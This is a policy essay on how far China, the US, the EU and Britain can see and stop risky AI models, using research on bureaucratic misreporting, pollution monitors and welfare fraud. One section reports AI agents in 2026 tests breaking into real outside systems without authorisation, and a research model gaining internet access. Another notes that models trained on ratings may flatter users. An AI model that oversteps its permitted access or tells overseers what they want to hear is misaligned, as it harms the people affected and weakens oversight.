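The United States has no federal equivalent of the CAC's review. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models, but only under voluntary agreements with developers. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make federal testing a condition of deployment. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had circulated a weaker draft, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Earlier that month, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. A task force can gather information, but it has no power over companies unless a law grants it.

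The government has indirect powers. Hengesbaugh notes that in recent months it has used export controls and other regulations to oversee risks from AI development. Gardels underrates these powers. Still, export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and they are an awkward tool for dealing with an unsafe experiment in California.

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about what 32,000 H100 chips could do in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. China's rules on public services do not cover such internal use. However, the companies write the summaries themselves, and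 the state has no power to approve a model before release.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers in the West. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can order a company to limit the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with nineteen other places that have no frontier developer, and finds that only the EU legally requires companies to evaluate the models they build.

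The EU's AI Office had somewhat more than 125 staff in 2025 to cover the whole AI Act. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of how it will use them. Schwab and colleagues also report the policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. A company may be able to meet Europe's requirements with extra paperwork while selling the same model everywhere. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and a company that changes its model for Europe may find it cheapest to use that version everywhere.

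Britain relies on the expertise of its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. No statute entitles the institute to access a model or lets it block one. Schwab and colleagues found that this is typical, with almost every evaluation body in their sample lacking the power to act on its findings.

| | What officials learn before release | Who tests models | What the government can stop |
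|---|---|---|---|
| China | Details and self-assessments of public services | Companies, then the CAC | The public launch of a service |
| United States | Safety frameworks and summaries under California law; more by agreement | Companies, and a federal centre by agreement | No general power; export controls in some cases |
| European Union | Documents and risk assessments for the most capable models | Companies; the AI Office may also test | Sale or use in the European market |
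| United Kingdom | What developers agree to share | The AI Security Institute, by agreement | Nothing under an AI-specific law |

The table supports part of Gardels's case. China and the EU can stop an AI service offered to the public, and China has been doing so for longer. No government in the table reliably sees what happens inside a laboratory before a model is ready to sell.

### Who learned of the break-ins

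In July 2026 the British institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of accidents in that year's capability tests, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The people with the test logs and those running the attacked systems were best placed to notice. Identity checks on users would have caught nothing because the user was Anthropic itself, and labels on AI-generated text would not have helped because the output was an intrusion.

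Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, had to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone could download, after guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help.

In the British case, a government body learned about dangerous behaviour first-hand because it ran the tests. It needed skilled staff and access to the models, but not mass surveillance or legal power over the developers. But developers grant that access voluntarily, so a company with something to hide could refuse.

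Mandatory reporting might not have filled the gap. California's SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk, but only if this happens outside an evaluation. A break-in during a test that hurt nobody would probably not count. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules that found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. A series of small incidents could therefore go unreported even if together they pointed to a serious problem.

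China may have had similar accidents. Companies' filings to the CAC aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has heard of any, or whether a company would have to tell it about an unreleased model. The evidence from 2026 therefore favours Britain's method on the first of the three claims, but it doesn't show how often Chinese officials learn of accidents in secret.

### Who stopped what

OpenAI voluntarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company reports that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. No general American law gives officials a comparable power. Gardels is right here, because the public had to rely on the company's willingness to halt its own work.

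If China's system is better, we would expect to find a Chinese release that the authorities stopped or changed for safety reasons. The best candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced on 24 October. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training data and from the environments where it practised tasks. Eight days before the announcement, the government had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and limiting AI tools that look for software vulnerabilities.

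The regulator probably did not force the change, although the sequence of events suggests it did. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), the company said it made the change because it did not want to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Baptista mentions no order from a regulator, and the proposed rules were still open for public comment. A company also has to filter its data before training on it, and eight days would have left very little time. Officials could have spoken to Moonshot privately or warned it about the draft in advance, which would leave the same public record as a voluntary decision. The record therefore cannot rule out intervention by the regulator, but it offers no positive evidence of it.

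The change was also modest. On Moonshot's own hacking benchmark, the released model scored 81 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The precautions therefore removed 9.5 points from a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. Whoever made the decision, Moonshot still released a model that was much better at hacking than its last one.

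Z.ai took a different precaution with GLM-5.3, a model announced in August that was, according to Axios, nearly as good at hacking as American AI. It held back the weights while it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights were public by late October, just as the ministries were proposing their controls. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model after that, and the government can't recall it either.

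The proposed export controls would at least create a checkpoint for open models. They cover 23 AI technologies and would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exclude access through programming interfaces, so foreigners could still use a powerful model on a Chinese company's servers. This exclusion makes some sense for safety, since a company that runs its own model can watch how people use it and cut them off. But AsiaOne describes the rules as an attempt to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and its competition with Washington, so protecting the rest of the world may not be their main purpose.

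DeepSeek and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers, have already completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A procedure therefore exists, but it is unclear from these two cases what would make officials reject a model. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may later set different rules for open models according to their risk.

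### Power without skill, and skill without power

China does best on legal power, at least over public services, but its technical skill is harder to judge. The CAC has years of practice in testing what chatbots say, but testing whether a model can help build a weapon or evade shutdown requires different experts, which China also has. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading specialists set up as a counterpart to other countries' institutes. Concordia AI runs its own platform for monitoring frontier risks, and in August 2026 it reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. But there is no evidence that findings like these can delay a launch.

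Britain and the United States have the opposite problem: they can measure a Chinese model but have no authority over its developer. Lawfare reports that they jointly tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, and found it roughly equal to American frontier models from about six months before. Open weights make such testing easy, but they also let a model spread before testers find anything worrying.

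Public risk assessments are rare. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 releases, about 1 per cent, had one before launch. Outsiders can therefore check little, though the regulator may have seen more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek (China), xAI (United States) and Mistral (Europe). Mistral came last, although the EU has the strictest law of the three. Such grades partly reward openness, but they don't suggest that any of these political systems has made its developers careful.

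Gardels's argument is weakest on whether the Party would be willing to act. The Party would probably crush an AI system that threatened its rule, but a model that helps a stranger abroad make a pathogen is a less obvious threat to it, as is a small accident in a laboratory that officials want to succeed. Gardels writes that in China the alignment of AI with humans means its alignment with the Party. If so, the monitoring system may work very well and still miss non-political dangers. Outsiders would learn more about the CAC's priorities from a single published refusal on grounds of biological risk or loss of control than from any of the lists it publishes of approved AI services.

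## Whether the truth reaches those who decide

A regulator can refuse a dangerous model only if it learns the model is dangerous. China's Cyberspace Administration relies on companies' own test results, usually filed through provincial offices, and companies and officials may both want the results to look good. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a ministry, delegates work to an agent, such as a city government, that knows more about local conditions and has different interests. The problem is worst when the principal judges agents by their own reports.

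Imagine an official who can either report an accident or hide it. Reporting it costs the official *b* in lost career prospects. Hiding it costs nothing unless superiors find out, which happens with probability *d*. The official then loses *b* and suffers an extra punishment *c* for the cover-up. Honesty pays if

*d* × (*b* + *c*) > *b*, or *d* > *b* / (*b* + *c*).

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 30, the chance of discovery must exceed 10/40, or 25 per cent, for officials to report bad news. If superiors become three times as harsh about bad news, the threshold rises to 30/60, or 50 per cent. If they also punish cover-ups three times as harshly, it falls back to 30/120, or 25 per cent. Fear therefore encourages lying only if officials fear the reaction to bad news more than the punishment for hiding it.

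Distortion also accumulates at each level of government. China has four levels below the centre: provinces, prefectures, counties and townships. If each level passed on 80 per cent of the bad news it received, the centre would hear about 41 per cent (0.8⁴) of the bad news that reached the townships.

### Why autocracy can make it worse

In an autocracy, an official's career depends on superiors instead of voters, so reporting bad news can seriously damage it. Lies are also less likely to be discovered, because fewer people outside the hierarchy can expose them. In a democracy, journalists, judges and opposition politicians can do so, and some of them benefit from it. Political scientists call this "fire-alarm" oversight, because outsiders raise the alarm. In "police-patrol" oversight, the government looks for problems itself.

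In an extreme case, the Soviet government executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked the results. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells an older story from China's Qin dynasty. The chancellor Zhao Gao, who was planning a revolt, presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some courtiers agreed with him, some kept quiet, and he later had those who had called it a deer prosecuted. Everyone could see that it was a deer, but Zhao Gao found out who would put loyalty to him above the truth, and taught the others that they would be punished for honesty.

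### Growth figures and satellite images

The economist Luis Martínez looked for such distortion in growth statistics using satellite images of lights at night, which governments can hardly falsify. Richer places generally emit more light. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* explains that Martínez compared 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and found that reported GDP rose more in autocracies for the same increase in light. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so that a true rate of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. Over 20 years, this exaggeration would make an economy look about 15 per cent larger than it was.

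The gap remained after Martínez adjusted for many differences in economic structure and development. Such differences could also have explained it, for instance if autocracies had more heavy industry and so produced less light for the same growth. The gap was larger when governments had more to gain from exaggerating growth or faced weaker constraints, which supports the explanation that they overstated it.

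But a false published figure does not prove that the leaders believe it. Li Keqiang, some years before becoming China's premier, reportedly admitted that the country's GDP estimates were unreliable. A government may also mislead foreigners while keeping better figures for itself. Democracies have manipulated statistics too, and Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* mentions Greece's public debt and Argentina's inflation rate. Martínez's result is good evidence that autocracies publish inflated numbers, but only indirect evidence that their rulers are badly informed.

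### Which complaints went to the province

Leaked emails show more directly what superiors hear. In *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) studied the leaked email archive of a Communist Party propaganda department in one prefecture in south-central China. The department read complaints that citizens had posted online and compiled the important ones in reports. It sent some reports to the province and kept the others inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what local officials knew with what they told the province.

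From January to November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 different complaints. It treated accusations of corruption, violence and other wrongdoing according to whom they implicated:

| Subject of the complaint | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
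| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

A county had "ties" if at least two of the prefecture's leaders were born or had worked there. Pan and Chen adjusted for other possible reasons to hold a complaint back, such as whether it affected many people, rested on personal experience or needed the province to act. Accusations against the prefecture were still about 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up to the province. The gap for counties with ties was 11 points, though this result is statistically weaker. Pan and Chen argue that each level of government wants to know about wrongdoing below it and to hide its own from the level above.

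The department mostly left information out instead of inventing it. Omissions are harder to punish, because each report that reached the province described a real complaint. Most of the posts stayed online, on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. The province could have read them, but it would have had to search for them.

The archive covers one prefecture and leaves out phone calls, meetings and other agencies' reports, so the province may have learned about some of the hidden cases in other ways. The prefecture does not seem unusual, however. In a random sample of 54 Chinese prefectures, 45 had the same pattern of career incentives, with ambitious local leaders under provincial superiors who had reached a senior rank. By December 2016, President Xi's anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of this prefecture's officials, including those citizens had accused.

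### The warning system in Wuhan

After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, China tried to stop local officials from holding back news of outbreaks. It spent 730 million yuan on a reporting and early-warning system, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* (2020). A hospital could enter a patient's details into a computer and notify Beijing at once. By 2013, 98 per cent of medical institutions at county level or above were connected and the average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours, according to an official report from that year quoted in The Regulatory Review's *The Delayed Response in Wuhan Reveals Legal Holes* (2020).

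The government also held a national exercise in July 2019 for dealing with an imported infectious disease, and Hubei province ran its own exercises before hosting the World Military Games, as the political scientist Dali Yang (2026) recounts. That March, the head of China's Centre for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had said he was very confident that nothing like SARS would happen again.

When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, Hubei's capital, that December, the direct line to Beijing did not work as planned. Doctors had instructions not to report cases without their supervisors' approval and not to tell the public anything without permission. The South China Morning Post quotes a doctor at a Wuhan fever clinic who had never heard of the system and would not have used it anyway: "There is no gain for you if you report." Local authorities silenced Ai Fen, who headed a hospital emergency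 department, after she raised the alarm without permission. The channel bypassed city officials, but the people who had to use it still worked for hospitals where superiors could punish them.

Some accounts are more favorable to the authorities. Nautilus' *What Really Inflamed the Coronavirus Epidemic* says that Wuhan's CDC told its provincial and national superiors about a suspected outbreak on 29 December, and that the city's health bureau urgently asked hospitals for information on possible cases the next day. In February 2020, Hubei officials gave Zhang Jixian an award for getting her hospital to report several cases on 29 December, as the political science site Good Authority notes. By then the officials had good reason to show that the system had worked, but accounts critical of them also mention the early report.

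If these dates are right, Beijing knew by the end of December that something was wrong, and the silence before that lasted weeks at most. A few weeks matter a great deal in an epidemic, but whatever went wrong in January was a failure to decide or to tell the public, and better reporting might not have prevented it. A new disease is also hard for any country to recognise, because its first patients seem to have ordinary pneumonia. The reluctance to report is therefore stronger evidence of a fault in China's system than the delay is.

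### Monitors that report by themselves

China has had more success with air pollution, where machines now report the readings. Local environmental bureaux used to collect the readings and submit them to the central government, which did not check them. A bureau could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. The central government judged local leaders partly on air quality, but it also rewarded economic growth, and cleaning the air could mean closing factories. Public doubts about the official readings grew after 2008, when the American embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings that were usually worse.

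From 2012, the Chinese government connected air-monitoring stations to a network that sent their data to Beijing in real time and published it every hour. Software raised an alert when nearby stations disagreed. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) identifies the date of the change in 123 cities with 654 stations and compares readings just before and just after it. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. The average after the change was 99.5, so cities had been reporting roughly 65, about 35 per cent less than the true figure.

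Satellite measurements showed no jump on the same dates, so the air itself had not become dirtier. The stations also kept using the same equipment to measure PM10. The rise was statistically significant in 33 of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could analyse separately, so the cheating was not universal. Poorer and more polluted cities had underreported the most. According to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), the published version of the study puts the average rise across these cities at about 30 per cent.

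Residents also responded. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply and stayed high. Better data may not have been the only cause, because the government was also publicising the dangers of smog at the time.

Accurate readings led to some improvement. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) found that real-time monitors led officials to punish local polluters more often and target them better, and that total pollution fell. The effect came from officials with career incentives, and was stronger where the data was harder to manipulate. So career ambition, which gives officials a reason to falsify data, can also lead them to reduce pollution if they can't falsify it.

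Officials still concentrated on what the monitors could detect. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used satellite data to show that pollution near automated monitors fell by 3.2 per cent compared with places farther away (*Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*). China's water monitors can only detect pollution from upstream, so local officials policed factories just upstream of a monitor and neglected those just downstream, according to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*.

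Informing the public can help even without elections. VoxDev's *Air pollution in China* describes an experiment in which researchers chose cities at random and had them rated on their openness about pollution. Over the next five years, air pollution in those cities was 8 to 10 per cent lower than in the others.

### Can officials capture the monitors?

Cities could still interfere with the readings after monitoring was automated, because local bureaux looked after the stations. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016, China's central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms that it chose and paid.

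Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, argue that cities then began to use other contracts to win the firms' favour. After the reform, a city became 16.6 percentage points more likely to have given another contract to the firm that ran its stations, from a starting rate of 12.5 per cent. After such a contract, pollution readings from the city's stations fell but satellite readings did not change. Officials also took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with these contracts, collusion cancelled between 65 and 130 per cent of what the reform had achieved.

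At a conference on the paper, the economist Lin Yang (2026) suggested more innocent explanations. A city has its own monitors, and hiring the firm that already runs the national ones may be easier and cheaper. The satellite data also has a resolution of only about 10 kilometres, so if a city moved its polluters a few kilometres away from a station, the station's readings would fall without any tampering while the satellite's stayed the same.

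Convenience does not easily explain why only cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion increased these contracts. The objection about satellites is harder to answer, so the evidence that cities courted the firms is stronger than the evidence that the firms falsified data in return. Lin Yang also points out that even if the firms did cheat, the reform made cheating more expensive, because a city now had to give the firm a real contract. Beijing sometimes catches the cheats. In a 2018 case in Linfen, where blocked inlets, water and electric fans had lowered readings by 30 to 50 per cent, the authorities detained 16 people, including staff of the firm that ran the stations.

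AI chips that report their own location could, like the air monitors, send data to a regulator without passing it through the owner's staff. But the owner would still have physical access to the chips, as Linfen's officials had to the sensors. Much of what a regulator needs to know about AI also depends on a person deciding that a model's behaviour in a test was alarming and writing it down, like the doctor at the fever clinic.

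### More inspections, little change

If reports are unreliable, a government can send inspectors to check. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with an environmental regulator in India. They doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants. Those plants complied only slightly more than others.

Duflo and colleagues favour the explanation that the random inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year, but might make ten visits to the plants it expected to be dirtiest. In the researchers' model of how plants and the regulator behave, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

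This complicates the lesson from China's air monitors. Taking discretion away from local officials removes an opportunity to cheat, but it also wastes their knowledge of which plants are likely to be dirty. Still, the Indian regulator's knowledge was poor, and the model predicts that better monitoring would reduce emissions. For AI, a small team that knows which laboratories take risks could achieve more than a large one that visits every data centre in turn.

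### Failures in democracies

Officials in democracies also interfere with monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether American air monitors, which local agencies run, stopped sampling when high pollution was forecast. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 per cent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Mu and colleagues examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The practice is far from universal, and outside researchers could detect it because they had access to the sampling records.

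Companies hide things from democratic regulators as well. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The American authorities exposed the fraud in 2015, after independent researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road. The regulators had a test, legal power and a free press, but the company still deceived them for years. AI developers who write their own safety summaries have a similar opportunity to mislead regulators.

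Democratic governments sometimes build systems that keep complaints from reaching anyone who can act on them. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts automatically and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it treated dual nationality as one sign of risk. The authority then demanded repayment from the families the algorithm flagged. Case officers could in theory have corrected the mistakes, but they rarely overcame the presumption of guilt. Official inquiries exposed both schemes long after the harm had begun.

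### Fewer failures, or fewer visible ones?

Niu uses both scandals to argue that a capable administration can hide its failures without meaning to. The "chancellor" in *The Chancellor Trap* stands for whatever controls the flow of documents to a ruler. Emperors made the final decisions, but they could not read everything, so power moved to the people who sorted and drafted their papers. In the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who began as messengers gained the authority to delay some reports and speed up others. Niu expects AI systems that search, summarise and draft to gain the same kind of influence in modern governments.

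To test part of this idea, Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. The measure of digital administration was a United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. The data on AI failures came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. Niu then tested whether a country was less likely to have any recorded incident in the year after its online services improved. Comparing each country with itself over time removed the influence of lasting differences between countries, such as language or legal traditions.

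In the main estimate, a rise of 0.1 in the index goes with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database records at least one incident (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). But the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. With just ten countries, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 1. A different statistical model gives a result significant at the 5 per cent level, but it can use only six of the countries.

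Better digital administration might prevent failures, or it might help officials settle them quietly before journalists hear of them. Niu prefers the second explanation, partly because the index shows no link with the number of incidents per head. But that number comes from the same news-based database, so it leaves out failures that nobody reported. The lack of a link also weakens the original finding, because a state that hid its failures should have fewer recorded incidents per head too. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule out real gains in safety.

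None of the ten countries is an autocracy, so the study cannot show how many AI accidents China hides. It does give a reason to distrust comparisons of countries' recorded incidents, because a low count could come from careful developers or from a press that doesn't report incidents.

### Could AI repair the reporting?

AI could bypass some of the people who now filter information. In Pan and Chen's study, provincial officials could have used software to read the public posts directly instead of relying on the propaganda department to choose complaints for them. A system that searched Wuhan's hospital records for unusual clusters of pneumonia could have been even more useful, because it would not have depended on a doctor's willingness to file a report. But it would have needed complete records and an official prepared to act on an alarm that might be false.

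The benefit disappears if the people being monitored supply the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and to exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell the software may also overstate its reliability. A leader who would have doubted a local official's report might then trust the same distorted information because it came from a computer.

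AI can also introduce its own distortions. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward a model for agreeing with the user. A minister who asks such a model to confirm that a policy is working may be told that it is, even when it isn't. A system that selects documents for the minister can mislead less obviously, because the minister never sees what it left out.

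Niu proposes that such systems record which documents they found but excluded, and why, and attach a mandatory counter-argument to important recommendations. These records would help only if someone independent of the office that runs the system could inspect them. An autocracy can appoint such inspectors, as Beijing did for its air monitors, but it also has to protect them when they find something their superiors don't want to know.

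## Whether the capacity serves the public or its rulers

Monitoring capacity makes a government better able to secure a collective good, but not more willing to do so. Leaders with accurate information can still use it for their own ends. They can use the same system to find a secret laboratory or a journalist's source, and they decide which to look for first.

### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor lies between two dangers. One is a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to restrain, named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful state, and the other is an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. A country stays in the corridor only while state and society keep pushing against each other. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) ask in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* what would happen to this balance if AI could match highly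 skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks.

They think AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A state could become despotic because AI makes monitoring cheap. Police now look at most camera footage only after someone reports a crime, but an AI system could analyse all of it continuously. Officials could then punish minor offences that they used to overlook, and many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely. In 2022, for example, Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this and police rarely mind, but the software made every case visible to the regulator.

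A state could also become powerless if companies, criminals and other private groups adopt AI faster than it does. They could use AI to create false identities or financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race" and point out that digital money has already helped both sides, since electronic payments made it harder to hide income in countries like India while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options. The corridor illustrates the two dangers well, but Bullock and colleagues offer no way to measure where a country stands in it, so it cannot be used to predict which danger will come first.

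### When weak government is the threat

Samuel Hammond, one of the three, expands on the danger of a weak state in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He argues that weakening the state is not the same as promoting liberty, because individual rights and the rule of law developed under strong central governments that could collect taxes and enforce judgments. In the Middle Ages, liberty mostly meant a lord's freedom to govern his own estate. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, whose cantons run many of their own affairs within a functioning state, with Afghanistan, where the state was so weak that the Taliban could win support by providing order.

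Hammond also expects monitoring in democracies to shift from governments to companies. The American constitution protects people from self-incrimination, so the police could not force a suspect to take a lie-detector test, even if AI made the test almost perfect. But an employer could secretly record a worker's face and analyse it afterwards. The law bans most employers from requiring lie-detector tests, but Hammond doubts anyone could enforce the ban against a hidden recording.

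A later part of the Foundation for American Innovation series describes where this could lead by the 2040s. In its scenario, regulators can no longer keep track of the economy, tax audits collapse, and rich neighbourhoods run their own facial-recognition networks. Some cities test their wastewater for engineered pathogens. But a city that detects a pathogen in its water still depends on its neighbours to contain the outbreak, so private security cannot replace a government that protects everyone.

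This is a scenario rather than a forecast, and Switzerland and Afghanistan differ in far more than the strength of their governments. Still, Hammond is right that restraining the state does not by itself restrain anyone else. The British and American governments already see only as much of an unreleased AI model as its developer agrees to show them.

### Payment cards that caught officials

A government can also monitor its own staff. Hammond cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. As railways and the telegraph reached more of the country, politicians could monitor distant officials, and the bureaucracy grew. Where monitoring was difficult, they had relied on small networks of people they trusted.

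A large experiment in India tested a modern version of this. The state of Andhra Pradesh guaranteed rural households 100 days of paid work a year and paid pensions to poor people who could not work. Local officials recorded who had worked, so they could claim wages for work nobody had done and keep the money. The state then introduced "Smartcards", which linked payments to a biometric check such as a fingerprint. Locally hired bank staff did the check and paid people in their own villages.

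For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, with about 19 million people, received the new system. After two years, the system handled only about half of the payments in the subdistricts that had it. The economists included everyone in those subdistricts in their analysis, even people who had not received cards, so their results measure what the government's decision achieved in practice, including the effect of delays.

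| Outcome | Change | Relative to subdistricts without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent collecting each work payment | 22 minutes less | 20% less |
| Wait between finishing work and collecting pay | 5.8 to 10 days less | 17% to 29% less |
| Household earnings from the work scheme | Higher | 24% more |
| Share of work-scheme money that went missing | 12.7 percentage points lower | 41% less |
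| Share of pension money that went missing | 2.8 percentage points lower | 47% less |
| Share of households that had worked on the scheme | 7.1 percentage points higher | 17% more |

Government spending on the work scheme did not change, so the extra earnings came from money that used to go missing. Judging by the figures, about 31 per cent of the spending (12.7 / 0.41) went missing without the cards. The new system cost the work scheme about $4 million and saved an estimated $38.5 million a year from theft. About nine in ten people who had used it preferred it to the old one.

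More households worked on the scheme because officials could less easily invent work. Before the cards, an official could claim wages in the name of someone who had neither worked nor been paid. Afterwards, that person had to appear for the wages to be paid, so officials had to provide real work. Muralidharan and colleagues found that theft fell only among people who had received a card, while payments became faster for everyone in villages with the new system. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that the biometric check reduced fraud and the bank staff reduced delays.

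Citizens gave the state their biometric data, but the system mainly exposed dishonest officials. Citizens also had good reason to cooperate, since they were the ones losing money.

Similar technology did much more harm in another programme. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), by the same economists, reported that when India introduced stricter biometric checks for food aid, corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point. In Jharkhand, the government cancelled ration cards it believed were fake, but a survey reported by The Wire found that about 88 per cent of them belonged to genuine households. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a critique published by Ideas for India, described the result as "pain without gain".

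In an earlier version of the study, Muralidharan and colleagues blamed most of the harm on how officials managed the change. They later recommended a fallback for when the system is offline and advised governments to put recipients' experience ahead of saving money. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* notes that Andhra Pradesh was better run than many Indian states and put great effort into the project, so others may struggle to repeat its success.

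### Capacity, democracy and trust in the pandemic

Stopping an epidemic is more like AI safety than paying wages is, because everyone benefits and people can free-ride on others' caution. The pandemic also makes it possible to compare almost every country, but governments differed widely in how honestly they reported COVID-19 deaths.

Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, therefore used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that earlier years would lead one to expect. They compared these with official counts up to September 2021. Adding their averages for reported and unreported deaths gives roughly these totals:

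| Deaths per 100,000 people | Officially reported | Estimated unreported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More democratic countries | 116 | 51 | 167 |
| More autocratic countries | 39 | 152 | 191 |

Official death rates are three times as high in democracies as in autocracies, but nearly all of that difference comes from underreporting in autocracies. After adjusting for wealth, age and other factors, Knutsen and Kolvani found no clear link between democracy and excess deaths overall. They did find a strong link with state capacity, with the highest capacity score associated with about 320 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than the lowest. Among high-capacity states, democracies had fewer excess deaths than autocracies.

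The study's main measure of capacity is how impartially officials follow the rules. A country with honest officials and few cameras would score well, so the result suggests that administrative capacity helps but is little evidence about surveillance. The death estimates are also uncertain. For countries without good records, a computer model estimated the deaths from 121 inputs, including some measures of democracy, which may have affected the comparison.

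Other studies agree about capacity but disagree about democracy. *COVID-19 and the state* (2021) found that more effective states did better once other factors were taken into account. The provisional results of *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* suggested that capacity mattered more than a government's accountability to its citizens.

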